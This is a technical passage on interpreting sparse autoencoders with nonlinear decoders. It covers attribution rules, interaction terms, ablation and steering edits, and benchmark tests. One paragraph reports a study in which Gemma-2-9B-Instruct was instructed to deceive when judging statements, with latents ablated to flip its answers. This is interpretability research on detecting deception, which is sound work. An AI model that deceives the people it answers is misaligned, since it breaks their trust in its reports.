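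Decoder directions also give links between latents that don't depend on any prompt. The dot product $d_s\cdot e_t$, which Ameisen and colleagues call a virtual weight, measures how strongly latent $s$ drives latent $t$ along the most direct path. Many large virtual weights turn out to be interference: they connect latents that never fire together, so they play no part in what the model does. To filter these out, Ameisen and colleagues multiply the virtual weight by how active the source is when the target is active:

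$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[z_t z_s]}{\mathbb{E}[z_t]}\; d_s\cdot e_t$$

The filtered links were easier to interpret, though some tiny weights moved to the top just because the two latents often fire together.

With a quadratic decoder, each pair of latents also has a virtual weight, $2\lambda_2\, m_{ij}\cdot e_t$. Two PolySAE dictionaries with 16,384 latents each would have 268 million links between single latents and about 2.2 trillion from pairs. An evaluator can calculate any of these weights on demand from the low-rank matrices, without storing them all. The difficulty is filtering out interference, because only a small fraction of pairs ever fire on the same token, and the filter would need reliable averages of $z_t z_i z_j$ for combinations that might occur only a handful of times in a corpus.

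An edge in an attribution graph gives the share of a latent's input that came from a source latent, which is different from the effect of removing that source. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, tested how well edges predict that effect, using pairs of TopK SAEs in neighbouring layers. On five public pairs, setting one latent to zero changed which latents the next layer's SAE selected in 74% to 89% of cases. The usual graph does not account for these changes. On one pair from Pythia-70M, its median error was 0.739, where 1 is the error of predicting no change. Adding the predicted changes to every latent's score and selecting again reduced the error to 0.121.

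Li's method pushes each active latent's decoder direction through the block between the two layers, which takes one Jacobian-vector product per latent. In an additive SAE, the latents' contributions sum, so these products cover scaling or removing any set of latents. In PolySAE, removing two latents together changes the reconstruction by a different amount than the sum of removing each. But any change to a token's 64 active latents still moves the reconstruction by a combination of their 64 decoder directions and the modes' 128 output columns. On GPT-2 Small, 192 products would therefore cover all such changes, three times as many as for an additive SAE.

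### Five rules for a nonlinear decoder

An evaluator who needs a share for each individual latent has to choose a rule for dividing $f(z) = p\cdot(g(z) - g(0))$, which is zero when every latent is off. The candidate rules are as follows.

| Rule | Share of latent $i$ |
|---|---|
| First-order direction only | $z_i\,(d_i\cdot p)$ |
| Leave-one-out | $f(z) - f(z \text{ with } z_i = 0)$ |
| Gradient times activation | $z_i\,\partial f/\partial z_i$, with the gradient at $z$ |
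| Integrated gradients | $z_i \int_0^1 \partial f/\partial z_i\,(\alpha z)\,d\alpha$ |
| Shapley value | average increase in $f$ when latent $i$ switches on, over all orders of switching on the active latents |

Integrated gradients scales the whole code up from zero and averages the gradient along the way. The Shapley value, from game theory, divides a joint payoff among players. With an additive decoder, all five rules give $z_i(d_i\cdot p)$.

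If $f = 2z_1 + z_2 + 3z_1z_2$ and both latents are 1, the total is 6. The first-order shares are 2 and 1, which leaves the interaction's 3 unassigned. Removing latent 1 leaves 1, and removing latent 2 leaves 2, so the leave-one-out shares are 5 and 4. The gradient is $2 + 3z_2 = 5$ for latent 1 and $1 + 3z_1 = 4$ for latent 2, so gradient times activation gives the same shares. Under both of these rules, the shares sum to 9 instead of 6.

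Integrated gradients averages each latent's gradient over the scaled codes $(\alpha, \alpha)$. Latent 1's gradient is $2 + 3\alpha$, which averages 3.5, and latent 2's is $1 + 3\alpha$, which averages 2.5. The Shapley value averages what each latent adds over the two orders in which the latents can switch on. Latent 1 adds 2 if it switches on first and 5 if it switches on second, an average of 3.5. Latent 2 adds 1 if first and 4 if second, an average of 2.5. Under both methods, the shares sum to 6.

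Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, explain such differences by expanding a function into terms and working out how each method divides every term. Their example is a score for "study room" that gets 3 points for a book and 2 more if a desk, a lamp and a book are all present, so the score is 5 when all three are there. Leave-one-out gives the book 5 and the desk and lamp 2 each, for a total of 9. The Shapley value gives the book 3⅔ and the desk and lamp ⅔ each.

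The same approach works for any polynomial decoder. Take a term with value $M$ that contains $n$ different latents, where latent $i$ has exponent $k_i$ and the exponents sum to $k$.

| Rule | Latent $i$'s share of the term | Handed out in total |
|---|---|---|
| First-order direction only | $M$ if $k = 1$, otherwise 0 | $M$ or 0 |
| Leave-one-out | $M$ | $nM$ |
| Gradient times activation | $k_i M$ | $kM$ |
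| Integrated gradients | $(k_i/k)\,M$ | $M$ |
| Shapley value | $M/n$ | $M$ |

The row for integrated gradients, which also appears in *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021), comes from averaging over $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. At the code $\alpha z$, the term's partial derivative with respect to $z_i$, multiplied by $z_i$, is $k_i\alpha^{k-1}M$. The average of $\alpha^{k-1}$ is $1/k$, so latent $i$ receives $k_iM/k$.

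Deng and colleagues say that gradient times activation assigns only first-order effects, because they treat the method as explaining the network with a linear model. If that description held for the polynomial decoder in the example, the attributions would be 2 and 1, but using the gradient at the actual code gives 5 and 4.

Integrated gradients and the Shapley value can differ when an exponent exceeds 1. Adding $3z_1^2z_2$ to the example raises the total to 9. Integrated gradients assigns 2 of the new term's 3 to latent 1 and 1 to latent 2, in proportion to their exponents. The Shapley value assigns 1.5 to each, because removing either latent removes the whole term.

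| Rule | $2z_1 + z_2 + 3z_1z_2 = 6$ | with $3z_1^2z_2$ added $= 9$ |
|---|---|---|
| First-order direction only | 2 + 1 = 3 | 2 + 1 = 3 |
| Leave-one-out | 5 + 4 = 9 | 8 + 7 = 15 |
| Gradient times activation | 5 + 4 = 9 | 11 + 7 = 18 |
| Integrated gradients | 3.5 + 2.5 = 6 | 5.5 + 3.5 = 9 |
| Shapley value | 3.5 + 2.5 = 6 | 5 + 4 = 9 |

Leave-one-out and gradient times activation also disagree on PolySAE's decoder, which contains squares and cubes of single latents. The two methods match only when every exponent is 1.

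### How far gradient times activation overshoots

Gradient times activation is popular because it is fast, so it helps to know the size of its error. Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions gives it exactly. Suppose that multiplying every latent by $\alpha$ multiplies a function $h$ by $\alpha^k$:

$$h(\alpha z) = \alpha^k h(z)$$

Differentiating both sides with respect to $\alpha$ and then setting $\alpha = 1$ gives

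$$\sum_i z_i\frac{\partial h}{\partial z_i} = k\,h(z)$$

PolySAE's decoder is the offset plus a part $y_1$ with $k=1$, a part $\lambda_2 y_2$ with $k=2$ and a part $\lambda_3 y_3$ with $k=3$. Applying the theorem to each part gives

$$\sum_i z_i\frac{\partial g}{\partial z_i} = y_1 + 2\lambda_2 y_2 + 3\lambda_3 y_3$$

The sum of the shares therefore includes the quadratic part twice and the cubic part three times. If the linear, quadratic and cubic parts contribute 10, 2 and 1 along some readout direction, the reconstruction's total is 13 but the shares sum to 17.

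A matching sum doesn't prove that interactions are absent, though. If the linear, quadratic and cubic parts are 10, −2 and 1, the true total is 9, and gradient times activation gives 10 − 4 + 3, which is also 9. An evaluator should look at the three parts separately, which is easy because PolySAE already computes them that way.

The theorem also suggests correcting the shares by dividing the quadratic part's by 2 and the cubic part's by 3. The corrected shares sum to the reconstruction and exactly match those from integrated gradients.

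The shares can exceed the total by more when the decoder has hidden ReLU layers. Suppose the decoder has one hidden unit with output $\mathrm{ReLU}(2z_1 + z_2 - 2.5)$. With both latents at 1, the output is 0.5. Gradient times activation gives shares of 2 and 1, which sum to six times the output, because it leaves out the bias of $-2.5$. Leave-one-out gives 0.5 to each latent, the Shapley value gives 0.25 to each, and integrated gradients gives 1/3 and 1/6. The gradient at the zero code is zero for both latents, so it doesn't provide a first-order direction for either one.

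### What the rules cost

For a token with 64 active latents, the general costs are these.

| Rule | Always sums to the whole | Cost for one readout direction |
|---|---|---|
| First-order direction only | no | 64 dot products |
| Leave-one-out | no | 65 decodings |
| Gradient times activation | no | one backward pass |
| Integrated gradients | yes | one backward pass per step along the path |
| Shapley value | yes | up to $2^{64}$ decodings, or about 64 per sampled order |

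The shares from integrated gradients sum exactly to the total only if the steps approximate the integral well. In the ReLU example, ten evenly spaced steps give 0.4 and 0.2, which sum to 0.6 instead of 0.5. The mismatch shows that the approximation is poor, and an evaluator can add steps until the mismatch disappears. This check doesn't work for Shapley values estimated by sampling orders. The increases within each order always add up to the total, so the estimated shares do too, even when they are far from their true values. An evaluator has to repeat the sampling and see how much the shares change.

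With PolySAE, both rules are exact and take little compute. The gradient of a cubic decoder along the path is a quadratic function of $\alpha$. The integral of such a function equals its average at the two points $\alpha = \tfrac12 \pm \tfrac{1}{2\sqrt3}$ (about 0.211 and 0.789), so two backward passes are enough.

The Shapley value has a closed form, which follows from expanding each mode. Let $s_{ir} = z_iU_{ir}$ be latent $i$'s part of the mode's sum $s_r$, and let $v_r = \sum_i s_{ir}^2$. Both rules give latent $i$ the share $s_{ir}s_r$ of the square $s_r^2$. Of the cube $s_r^3$, its shares are

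$$\text{integrated gradients: } s_{ir}s_r^2, \qquad \text{Shapley: } s_{ir}s_r^2 + \tfrac12 s_{ir}\,(v_r - s_{ir}s_r)$$

The evaluator multiplies these by $\lambda_2$ or $\lambda_3$ and by the dot product of the mode's output column with $p$, sums over modes, and adds the first-order share. This takes about as much computation as decoding the token once. As a check, if two latents contribute 2 and 1 to a mode, the cube of their sum is 27. Integrated gradients divides it into 18 and 9, and the Shapley value divides it into 17 and 10.

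### Keeping interactions separate

When the decoder allows it, the best report doesn't divide the interactions at all. It lists what each latent supplies on its own, then what each pair supplies, then each triple. For PolySAE, these items are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{latent } i:&\quad z_i d_i + \lambda_2 z_i^2 m_{ii} + \lambda_3 z_i^3 t_{iii}\\
\text{pair } i,j:&\quad 2\lambda_2 z_iz_j m_{ij} + 3\lambda_3\big(z_i^2z_j t_{iij} + z_iz_j^2 t_{ijj}\big)\\
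\text{triple } i,j,k:&\quad 6\lambda_3 z_iz_jz_k t_{ijk}
\end{aligned}$$

The items sum to the reconstruction minus the offset, counting each latent's squares and cubes as part of that latent's item. The full list is too long to print, so the evaluator can show the largest items and give the total of the rest on a separate line.

One can rank items by their contribution to the whole reconstruction by using $g(z) - b$ as the readout direction. In the toy example, the reconstruction's squared length is 22. Star accounts for 4 of this, coffee for 9 and their interaction for 9. The Shapley value would split the interaction equally, giving star 8.5 and coffee 13.5. These shares are correct, but they don't show that about two fifths of the total exists only because both latents are on. Determining whether a large interaction item means anything requires separate tests.

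The same list exists in principle for a deep decoder. The item for a pair is

$$g(z_{ij}) - g(z_i) - g(z_j) + g(0)$$

where $z_{ij}$ is the code with only latents $i$ and $j$ left on, and $z_i$ and $z_j$ keep only one of them. Deng and colleagues prove that this quantity, known in game theory as the Harsanyi dividend, collects every term of the function's expansion that involves exactly those two latents. But a deep decoder's list doesn't stop at triples, and with 64 active latents it can have $2^{64}$ items. The calculation also decodes codes with one or two active latents, which the decoder may never have met in training. The Shapley value has the same weakness. Integrated gradients avoids it in part, since it keeps all the latents on and only lowers their levels, so it is the more practical rule for deep decoders.

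Some tasks, such as pruning a graph or choosing which latents to label first, need one number per latent. Deng and colleagues propose three principles for judging how an effect is divided. An effect that one variable has alone should go entirely to that variable, an interaction should go only to the variables involved, and their shares should add up to the whole interaction. The first-order rule breaks the third principle because it leaves interactions out, and leave-one-out breaks it because it counts them more than once. Gradient times activation also breaks the first principle, since it counts a latent's squared term twice. Integrated gradients and the Shapley value satisfy all three.

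Integrated gradients and the Shapley value can rank latents differently. For $f = 0.4z_2 + 3z_1^2z_2$ with both latents at 1, integrated gradients gives latent 1 the larger share (2 versus 1.4), while the Shapley value gives latent 2 the larger share (1.9 versus 1.5). For PolySAE, where both methods take little compute, the Shapley value seems the better default because it uses only whether each latent is on or off. Recording latent 1's level as its square and adjusting the decoder to match would leave every reconstruction unchanged, but it would change the integrated-gradients shares of $3z_1^2z_2$ from 2 and 1 to 1.5 and 1.5. PolySAE's encoder is linear before selection, but that is only a weak reason to treat $z_1$ rather than $z_1^2$ as the true level.

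One can object that every division of a product is a convention. In $3z_1z_2$, each latent is necessary for all of the 3 and neither produces any of it alone, so giving them 1.5 each makes no more sense than crediting half of a rectangle's area to its width. The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies four axioms, one of which requires equal shares for interchangeable players, but the objector can reject the axioms.

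The objection holds for the product, and it is the main reason to report interactions separately. But some rules are still worse than others, because shares that sum to 9 when the total is 6 can't serve as percentages, whether or not one accepts the axioms. When a task requires single-latent shares, the evaluator should state the rule and check whether the conclusion survives a change from the Shapley value to integrated gradients. If both methods rank the same 20 latents highest, the choice between them hardly matters.

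Listing interaction terms separately still depends on the convention of measuring every latent from zero. Changing one latent's baseline changes the decoder directions of other latents. For example, if latent 2 is at 1 on nearly every token and we measure it from there, $3z_1z_2$ looks like an ordinary contribution of $3z_1$ on most tokens. Zero is a natural baseline for a latent that is usually off, because zero then means the feature is absent. For latents that are almost always on, the evaluator should list their firing frequency alongside their interaction terms.

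Leave-one-out contributions are still useful for ablating a latent. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) defines attribution for a specified edit of the activation as the edit multiplied by the gradient of the model's output, which takes one backward pass per prompt. For an additive SAE, switching off latent $i$ is the edit $-z_id_i$. With a nonlinear decoder, the edit is minus the latent's leave-one-out contribution, so someone about to ablate a latent needs that contribution. It doesn't matter here that leave-one-out contributions fail to sum to the reconstruction, because each one describes a separate experiment.

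### Exact shares in the product space

Bilinear autoencoders need none of these rules for their own output, because $\hat{X}$, their estimate of $X = xx^{\top}$, is a sum of one matrix $z_iW_i$ per latent. The contributions also sum for any number that is linear in the matrix. For a readout direction $p$,

$$p^{\top}\hat{X}p = \sum_i z_i\,\big(p^{\top}W_ip\big)$$

which estimates $(p\cdot x)^2$. A probe or a later latent reads $p\cdot x$ itself, and taking the square root brings the problem back. Suppose two latents contribute 9 and 16 to the squared readout, so the total is 25 and the readout's size is 5. Removing the first latent lowers the readout by 1 and removing the other lowers it by 2, which sum to only 3. The Shapley value divides the 5 into 2 and 3, while integrated gradients gives 1.8 and 3.2. The readout's sign is unknown, and if negative contributions outweigh the positive ones,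 the square root doesn't exist.

Attribution would be exact for a later unit that multiplies two readouts, because its output, $(l\cdot x)(r\cdot x) = l^{\top}Xr$, is linear in $X$. Latent $i$'s share of the unit's estimated output is $z_i\,l^{\top}W_ir$. Removing the gating function from a gated layer turns it into a layer of such units, and Dooms and colleagues cite earlier work in which gated layers lost almost no accuracy after this change. A model that keeps the gating function applies a nonlinearity to one of the two readouts, so this formula no longer gives each latent's share.

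Links across layers are harder. Each layer adds a vector $u$ to the activation, and additive dictionaries benefit because a latent's contribution passes on unchanged next to $u$. In the product space, the sum turns into

$$(x+u)(x+u)^{\top} = xx^{\top} + xu^{\top} + ux^{\top} + uu^{\top}$$

The two middle terms mix the old activation with the new vector, and no latent in the earlier dictionary has a fixed share of them. An attribution graph built from bilinear autoencoders would need a rule for dividing these terms among latents, even if every layer in between were frozen.

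Even exact shares can fail to be reproducible. Dooms and colleagues compared bilinear autoencoders that differed only in the strength of their sparsity penalty. When the penalties were similar, the spaces their dictionaries cover agreed by more than 90%, but individual latents agreed by only 15% to 50%. Two such autoencoders could give nearly the same $\hat{X}$ for a token but divide it among quite different latents.

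## Ablating and steering

Attribution divides a reconstruction among latents, but it can't show whether the language model uses any of the shares. To find out, an evaluator has to change the activation and measure what happens to the output. The usual test is ablation, which removes what a latent adds and lets the remaining layers run. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, write the standard edit for a set $S$ of latents as

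$$x' = x - \sum_{i\in S} z_i d_i$$

Subtracting a latent's $z_id_i$ from the activation removes its whole contribution if the decoder is additive, but only the first-order part if the decoder is nonlinear. In the toy example, star at 2 and coffee at 3 give the reconstruction (2, 3, 3), where the last 3 comes from their interaction. Suppose the language model's actual activation is (2.1, 2.9, 3.2), so the error term is (0.1, −0.1, 0.2). Subtracting star's $z_id_i$, which is (2, 0, 0), leaves (0.1, 2.9, 3.2). This still contains the interaction, even though star is supposed to be gone. If later layers use the third coordinate to detect "Starbucks", the evaluator would wrongly conclude that the star latent plays no part in detecting it.

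### The edit for a nonlinear decoder

The correct edit takes five steps, repeated at every token where the latent fires.

1. Run the language model up to the SAE's layer and record the activation $x$.
2. Encode $x$, including the selection step, to get the code $z$.
3. Copy the code and set latent $i$ to zero in the copy, which gives $z_{-i}$. Don't run the selection again, because TopK would fill the empty place with the next-highest latent.
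4. Decode both codes and take the difference, $\Delta_i = g(z) - g(z_{-i})$.
5. Replace $x$ with $x - \Delta_i$, run the later layers, and compare the output with that of the unedited model.

The difference $\Delta_i$ is the latent's leave-one-out contribution. For star it is (2, 0, 3), so the edited activation is (0.1, 2.9, 0.2). With an additive decoder, $\Delta_i$ equals $z_id_i$. An easy check of the code is therefore to set $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_3$ to zero in a PolySAE, which should give the same results as the standard edit. The ratio $\lVert\Delta_i - z_id_i\rVert / \lVert\Delta_i\rVert$ measures the standard edit's error relative to the size of $\Delta_i$, and is 0.83 for star.

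A bilinear autoencoder doesn't return an activation, so this procedure needs the eigenvector stand-in and its borrowed sign.

### Keeping the error term

The edited activation $x - \Delta_i$ equals $g(z_{-i})$ plus the original error term. Some evaluators leave out the error and insert $g(z_{-i})$ alone. They then have to compare the output with a run on the full reconstruction $g(z)$ rather than with the intact model, because otherwise they would attribute damage from the missing error to the latent. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) uses the full reconstruction as its baseline in this way.

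The two methods can disagree even with the right baseline. Suppose a later unit outputs the amount by which the third coordinate exceeds 3.1. On the actual activation it outputs 0.1, and ablating star reduces this to 0. On the reconstruction, the third coordinate is 3, so the unit already outputs 0 and ablating star appears to have no effect.

The error term is often much larger than the edit. In Tiwari and colleagues' experiment, the average cosine between activation and reconstruction was 0.89, which implies an error of at least about 46% of the activation's length. Their main ablation removed 5.7% of that length. Inserting the reconstruction would therefore have changed the activation about eight times as much as the ablation they wanted to measure.

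Keeping the error can also make an intervention less effective. Karvonen and colleagues keep it in two of their tests but leave it out of RAVEL, which tests whether an intervention can make the language model treat one city as another. Including the error there often lowered the score by about 0.02, likely because it still carries information about the original city. An ablation that keeps the error measures what the latent contributes, which can be less than what the model would lose if the concept disappeared entirely.

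An additive SAE with the same star and coffee latents would reconstruct (2, 3, 0) and leave the interaction in its error term. Ablating star would then leave the third coordinate unchanged, while the same ablation in PolySAE removes 3 units of it. PolySAE's latent would have the larger effect because its decoder assigns more of the activation to it, so an evaluator comparing dictionaries should report the length of each edit next to its effect.

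### Effects that vary with context

With a nonlinear decoder, the direction of the edit from ablating a latent depends on which other latents are active. Suppose the star latent has activation 2 on 100 tokens, and the coffee latent has activation 3 on ten of them. Ablating star subtracts (2, 0, 0) on the 90 tokens without coffee and (2, 0, 3) on the ten with it. The average edit is (2, 0, 0.3), which doesn't match the edit on any token.

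The remedy is to run the ablation on many tokens and report the spread as well as the average, for instance the median and the tenth and ninetieth percentiles. It also helps to split the tokens by whether the latent's strongest partner is on. To measure how much the direction varies, the evaluator can scale every $\Delta_i$ to length one, average them, and take the length of the average. This length is 1 for any latent of an additive decoder. For star it is 0.96, and it would be 0.88 if coffee were on for half the tokens.

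Effects vary between prompts for additive SAEs too, because the latent's level and the model's sensitivity both change. Guo and colleagues split the first-order effect of an ablation into the average level times the average sensitivity, plus the covariance of the two. The covariance was larger than the product of the averages for a substantial share of the latents they selected. An evaluator therefore can't save time by ablating a latent only at its average level on a typical prompt.

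### Joint ablations and the interaction contrast

Switching off two latents together removes $\Delta_{ij} = g(z) - g(z_{-ij})$, where $z_{-ij}$ is the code with both at zero. With a nonlinear decoder, this differs from $\Delta_i + \Delta_j$ by

$$c_{ij} = \Delta_i + \Delta_j - \Delta_{ij}$$

For star and coffee, $c_{ij}$ is (2, 0, 3) + (0, 3, 3) − (2, 3, 3) = (0, 0, 3). In PolySAE, $c_{ij}$ also includes the triple terms that involve both latents and a third active latent. For an additive decoder, $c_{ij}$ is always zero.

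To see whether the two latents interact in their effect on an output $F$, such as the score of the next token, the evaluator computes the interaction contrast:

$$I_{ij} = F(x) - F(x-\Delta_i) - F(x-\Delta_j) + F(x-\Delta_{ij})$$

The contrast is zero if the two single effects add up to the joint effect. If the output is 1 when both latents are on and 0 otherwise, the contrast is 1. If either latent is enough to keep the output at 1, the joint ablation has an effect of 1 and the contrast is −1, but each single ablation has no effect, so ablating the latents one at a time would miss both.

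Since interactions can also arise in the later layers, a nonzero contrast doesn't show that the decoder's interaction terms matter. One more run, on the activation with only $c_{ij}$ removed, separates the two sources:

$$I_{ij} = \underbrace{F(x) - F(x-c_{ij})}_{\text{decoder}} + \underbrace{F(x-c_{ij}) - F(x-\Delta_i) - F(x-\Delta_j) + F(x-\Delta_{ij})}_{\text{later layers}}$$

If $F$ is linear, the later layers' part is zero. It can be nonzero if $F$ is nonlinear. Suppose the activation is (2, 3, 3) with no error, and $F$ is the third coordinate plus any amount by which the sum of the first two exceeds 4. The intact output is 4, and it falls to 0 if we remove star, coffee or both. The single effects sum to 8 and the joint effect is 4, so the contrast is 4. Removing only the interaction changes the activation to (2, 3, 0) and reduces the output from 4 to 1. The decoder's interaction therefore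 accounts for 3 of the contrast of 4, and the later layers account for the other 1.

A token with 64 active latents has too many pairs to run each one through the language model. Decoding takes much less compute, so the evaluator can compute $c_{ij}$ for every pair, rank the pairs by the dot product of $c_{ij}$ with the gradient of $F$, and run the model on both the top pairs and a random sample.

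Even in an additive SAE, ablating more latents can have a smaller effect. Tiwari and colleagues instructed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to deceive when judging statements true or false, and ablated growing sets of latents. Ablating 96 latents flipped 31% of the answers, but ablating 126 flipped only 10%. The model's average preference for "True" over "False" fell from 2.28 to 0.10 and then recovered to 1.87. They explain that the last 30 latents pushed the answer the other way. That would require no interaction between latents, since effects of opposite sign cancel when they add. Ablating those 30 latents alone would test the explanation, because if the effects add, the preference should rise by about 1.77.

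### Codes outside the training data

Setting one latent to zero can produce a code unlike any the decoder was trained on. A nonlinear decoder has to extrapolate to such a code, whereas in an additive decoder each latent still adds its fixed vector.

Suppose latent A fires at level 1, sometimes alone, and adds 1 to some coordinate. Latent B fires only together with A, also at level 1, and together they add 3. In an additive decoder, B must contribute 2, so ablating A leaves 2. In a quadratic decoder, B could contribute 2 with no interaction, or 6 with an interaction of −4. Both versions fit the training data perfectly, but ablating A leaves 2 in the first and 6 in the second. The measured effect of A therefore depends on which version training happened to produce.

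The evaluator can detect such cases by checking, on a large sample of text, whether the remaining active latents ever fire without the ablated one. The remedy is to use activation levels from real inputs. In *RAVEL*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out that most conceivable interventions set a representation to a value that no input produces. They instead use interchange interventions, which give a feature the value it takes on another real input.

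With a nonlinear decoder, the whole combination of latent levels has to be realistic, not just the new level of one latent. The evaluator should choose a donor token whose other active latents resemble those of the original, and replace latents that always fire together as a group. In the example, A and B should be replaced together. Replacing a latent with its average level, another common form of ablation, is a poor substitute because the latent may never take that level. A latent that is at 10 on a tenth of tokens and at 0 on the rest has an average of 1.

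### Large effects that don't recur

A latent with a large ablation effect can also be specific to one training run of the SAE. Delisle and Tan trained TopK SAEs with different random seeds on ten language models and ranked latents by how much zeroing each one raised the model's loss. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 highest-ranked latents had no match in another run with a decoder cosine similarity of at least 0.7, compared with about 27 of 50 random latents.

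The cause was a single direction that accounts for most of the variance in the activations of many models, because a few coordinates take very large values on certain tokens. The SAEs reconstructed this direction by combining several latents whose components in other directions cancelled, and the combination differed between runs. Ablating one of these latents broke the cancellation. When Delisle and Tan removed only the part of the latent's contribution that lay outside the dominant direction, they still got 88–100% of the damage in the four models they checked. Removing the direction before training and adding it back to the reconstruction afterwards raised the share of top-50 latents that recurred across runs from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%.

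GPT-2 and Pythia-1.4B were among the worst affected models, and PolySAE's test models include GPT-2 Small and Pythia-1.4B. A polynomial decoder adds another way for contributions to cancel, because an interaction term can offset a first-order term. Comparing decoder directions wouldn't reveal this, so an evaluator should compare the contributions $\Delta_i$ instead.

Some evidence for that advice comes from image models. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, ablated a latent, then ablated its closest match in an SAE trained from another seed, and compared the resulting changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the squared distance between the two changes was at most a quarter of the first change's squared size. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size. A rule based on the cosines of the encoder and decoder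 directions mispredicted the outcome for 57 to 86 of 2,560 pairs per setting, while a rule based on what the two latents add at the edited layer was wrong for 23 to 34. Li devised the second rule after seeing the results, but its advantage held on a new sample of latents. The second rule applies directly to nonlinear decoders, with $\Delta_i$ as the contribution.

### Attribution scores against real interventions

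Running an ablation for every latent is slow, so researchers often pick latents by a score that is faster to compute. Two 2026 studies of additive SAEs tested how well such scores predict the effects of real interventions.

Guo and colleagues used SAEs for GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B on eleven tasks, such as naming a country's capital or language. They chose latents on 7,063 prompts and measured effects on another 1,755. For each latent, they made two predictions of how an edit would change the log-probability of the correct answer. One came from regressing that log-probability on the latent's score at the last token, and the other from multiplying the edit by the model's gradient.

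For small steering steps, the gradient prediction was almost exact, with a median ratio of real to predicted effect between 1.000 and 1.001. The regression coefficients were typically 130 to 400 times too large. For ablations of single latents, the gradient predicted the right sign in 91% to 97% of cases and the regression in 17% to 35%. The regression's rates are below chance, but Guo and colleagues count a prediction of zero as wrong, and the regression predicts zero for any latent that never fires at the last token. For about a third of the latents selected on GPT-2 and the Gemma models, the regression predicted almost no change although the gradient predicted a real one.

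The scores also rank the latents differently. Each of 28 comparisons covered the latents selected for one task. The gradient score ranked the latent with the largest steering effect first in 16 comparisons, the importance statistic that had selected the latents in three, and the regression coefficient in one.

Tiwari and colleagues started from a probe that separates true from false statements. They ranked latents by how closely their decoder directions align with the probe, and separately by how sensitive the model's answer is to each latent's level. The two top-100 lists shared 12 latents. They then ablated sets of 16 latents and counted how many answers flipped.

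| Latents ablated | Answers flipped |
|---|---|
| Chosen by alignment and activity together | 17.6% |
| High on both lists | 12.1% |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% |
| Highest gradient | 5.4% |
| Random | 0.8% |

The gradient may have done worse for Tiwari and colleagues than for Guo and colleagues because the two studies use it differently. Tiwari and colleagues rank latents by the average size of the gradient alone. A latent can score high on that even if it is off on nearly every prompt, leaving nothing to ablate. This ranking also ignores the gradient's sign, so the chosen latents can push the answer in opposite directions. Guo and colleagues avoid both problems by multiplying the gradient by the actual edit.

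With a nonlinear decoder, the score to use is the dot product of $-\Delta_i$ with the gradient of $F$ at $x$, because gradient times activation overcounts squared and cubed terms.

### SCR, TPP, RAVEL and unlearning

Four of the tests in SAEBench are interventions, and each requires some change for a nonlinear decoder.

Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a biased classifier. Karvonen and colleagues train it on biographies of male professors and female nurses only, so it learns gender along with profession. They then ablate the latents that contribute most to a gender probe and test the classifier on a balanced set. The score is

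$$S_{\mathrm{SCR}} = \frac{A_{\text{ablated}} - A_{\text{biased}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{biased}}}$$

where $A$ is the accuracy at predicting profession and the oracle is a classifier trained on profession directly. If ablation raises accuracy from 0.60 to 0.74 and the oracle reaches 0.95, the score is 0.40.

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) trains one probe per class, such as dentist or architect. It then ablates the latents that matter most for one class and checks whether only that class's probe loses accuracy. If accuracy falls by an average of 0.20 for the matching probes and 0.05 for the others, the score is 0.15. Karvonen and colleagues' printed formula subtracts the original accuracy from the ablated accuracy, which would make this score −0.15, so anyone reimplementing the test should reverse the sign.

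SCR and TPP both need two changes. The evaluator should choose latents by the average of $\Delta_i\cdot p$, where $p$ is the probe direction, instead of by $z_i(d_i\cdot p)$. The ablation should then switch off all the chosen latents together and decode once, because subtracting 20 separate $\Delta_i$ would remove the interaction between each pair twice. These changes make both tests well defined, but they don't fix the unreliability that Chanin found.

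RAVEL tests whether a dictionary separates the attributes of one entity. The evaluator copies some latents from the token "Tokyo" to the token "Paris", decodes, and lets the model continue. If the evaluator copies the latents for country, the model should place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French. Huang and colleagues measure Cause, the share of prompts where the target attribute changes as intended, and Iso, the share where other attributes stay the same. The score is the average of the two. In SAEBench, a supervised method scored 0.87.

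The formula can stay the same, but two things need checking. The edited code mixes latents from Tokyo and Paris, some of which may never fire together on real text. The evaluator also finds the latents to copy by training a mask that starts out soft, so a latent is partway between its two levels for part of the training. An additive decoder's output is then partway between the two results as well, but a nonlinear decoder's output may not be, so the two training epochs that SAEBench uses may be too few.

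For the unlearning test, the evaluator picks 10 or 20 latents that fire often on biology papers and rarely on ordinary text, and sets them to a level between −25 and −200. The score is the lowest accuracy on a hazardous-biology test among the settings that keep accuracy on unrelated questions above 99%.

At such levels, the squared terms of a polynomial decoder can swamp the rest of the edit. At −100, a latent that contributes $z$ along its decoder direction and $0.1z^2$ along a perpendicular axis adds −100 along the first and 1,000 along the second. A workable replacement removes the chosen latents' joint contribution $\Delta_S$ and then pushes a fixed distance $c$ against each one that fires:

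$$x' = x - \Delta_S - c\sum_{i\in S,\, z_i>0} \frac{\Delta_i}{\lVert\Delta_i\rVert}$$

For an additive decoder with vectors of length one, this is identical to the original test at a level of $-c$.

### Steering with a raised latent

Steering adds a feature instead of removing one. With an additive decoder, the evaluator adds $\alpha d_i$ to the activation at each token. The counterpart for a nonlinear decoder is the decoded difference for a raised latent:

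$$x' = x + g(z_{i\to a}) - g(z)$$

where $z_{i\to a}$ is the code with latent $i$ set to level $a$. On a token where coffee is at 3 and star is off, raising star to 2 adds (2, 0, 3). The fixed vector would add only (2, 0, 0). The decoded difference changes from token to token, so the evaluator has to encode and decode again for every token the model generates.

Setting a latent to a high level is riskier with a nonlinear decoder than with an additive one. At five times the highest level seen in training, a latent's cubed term is 125 times as large as it is at that highest level. Even with additive decoders, Guo and colleagues found that at five times the maximum, the gradient prediction was off by more than half the real effect for most latents. An evaluator should keep $a$ within the observed range and check that the output still makes sense. Tiwari and colleagues, for instance, interpreted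 an effect only if the model still answered "True" or "False".

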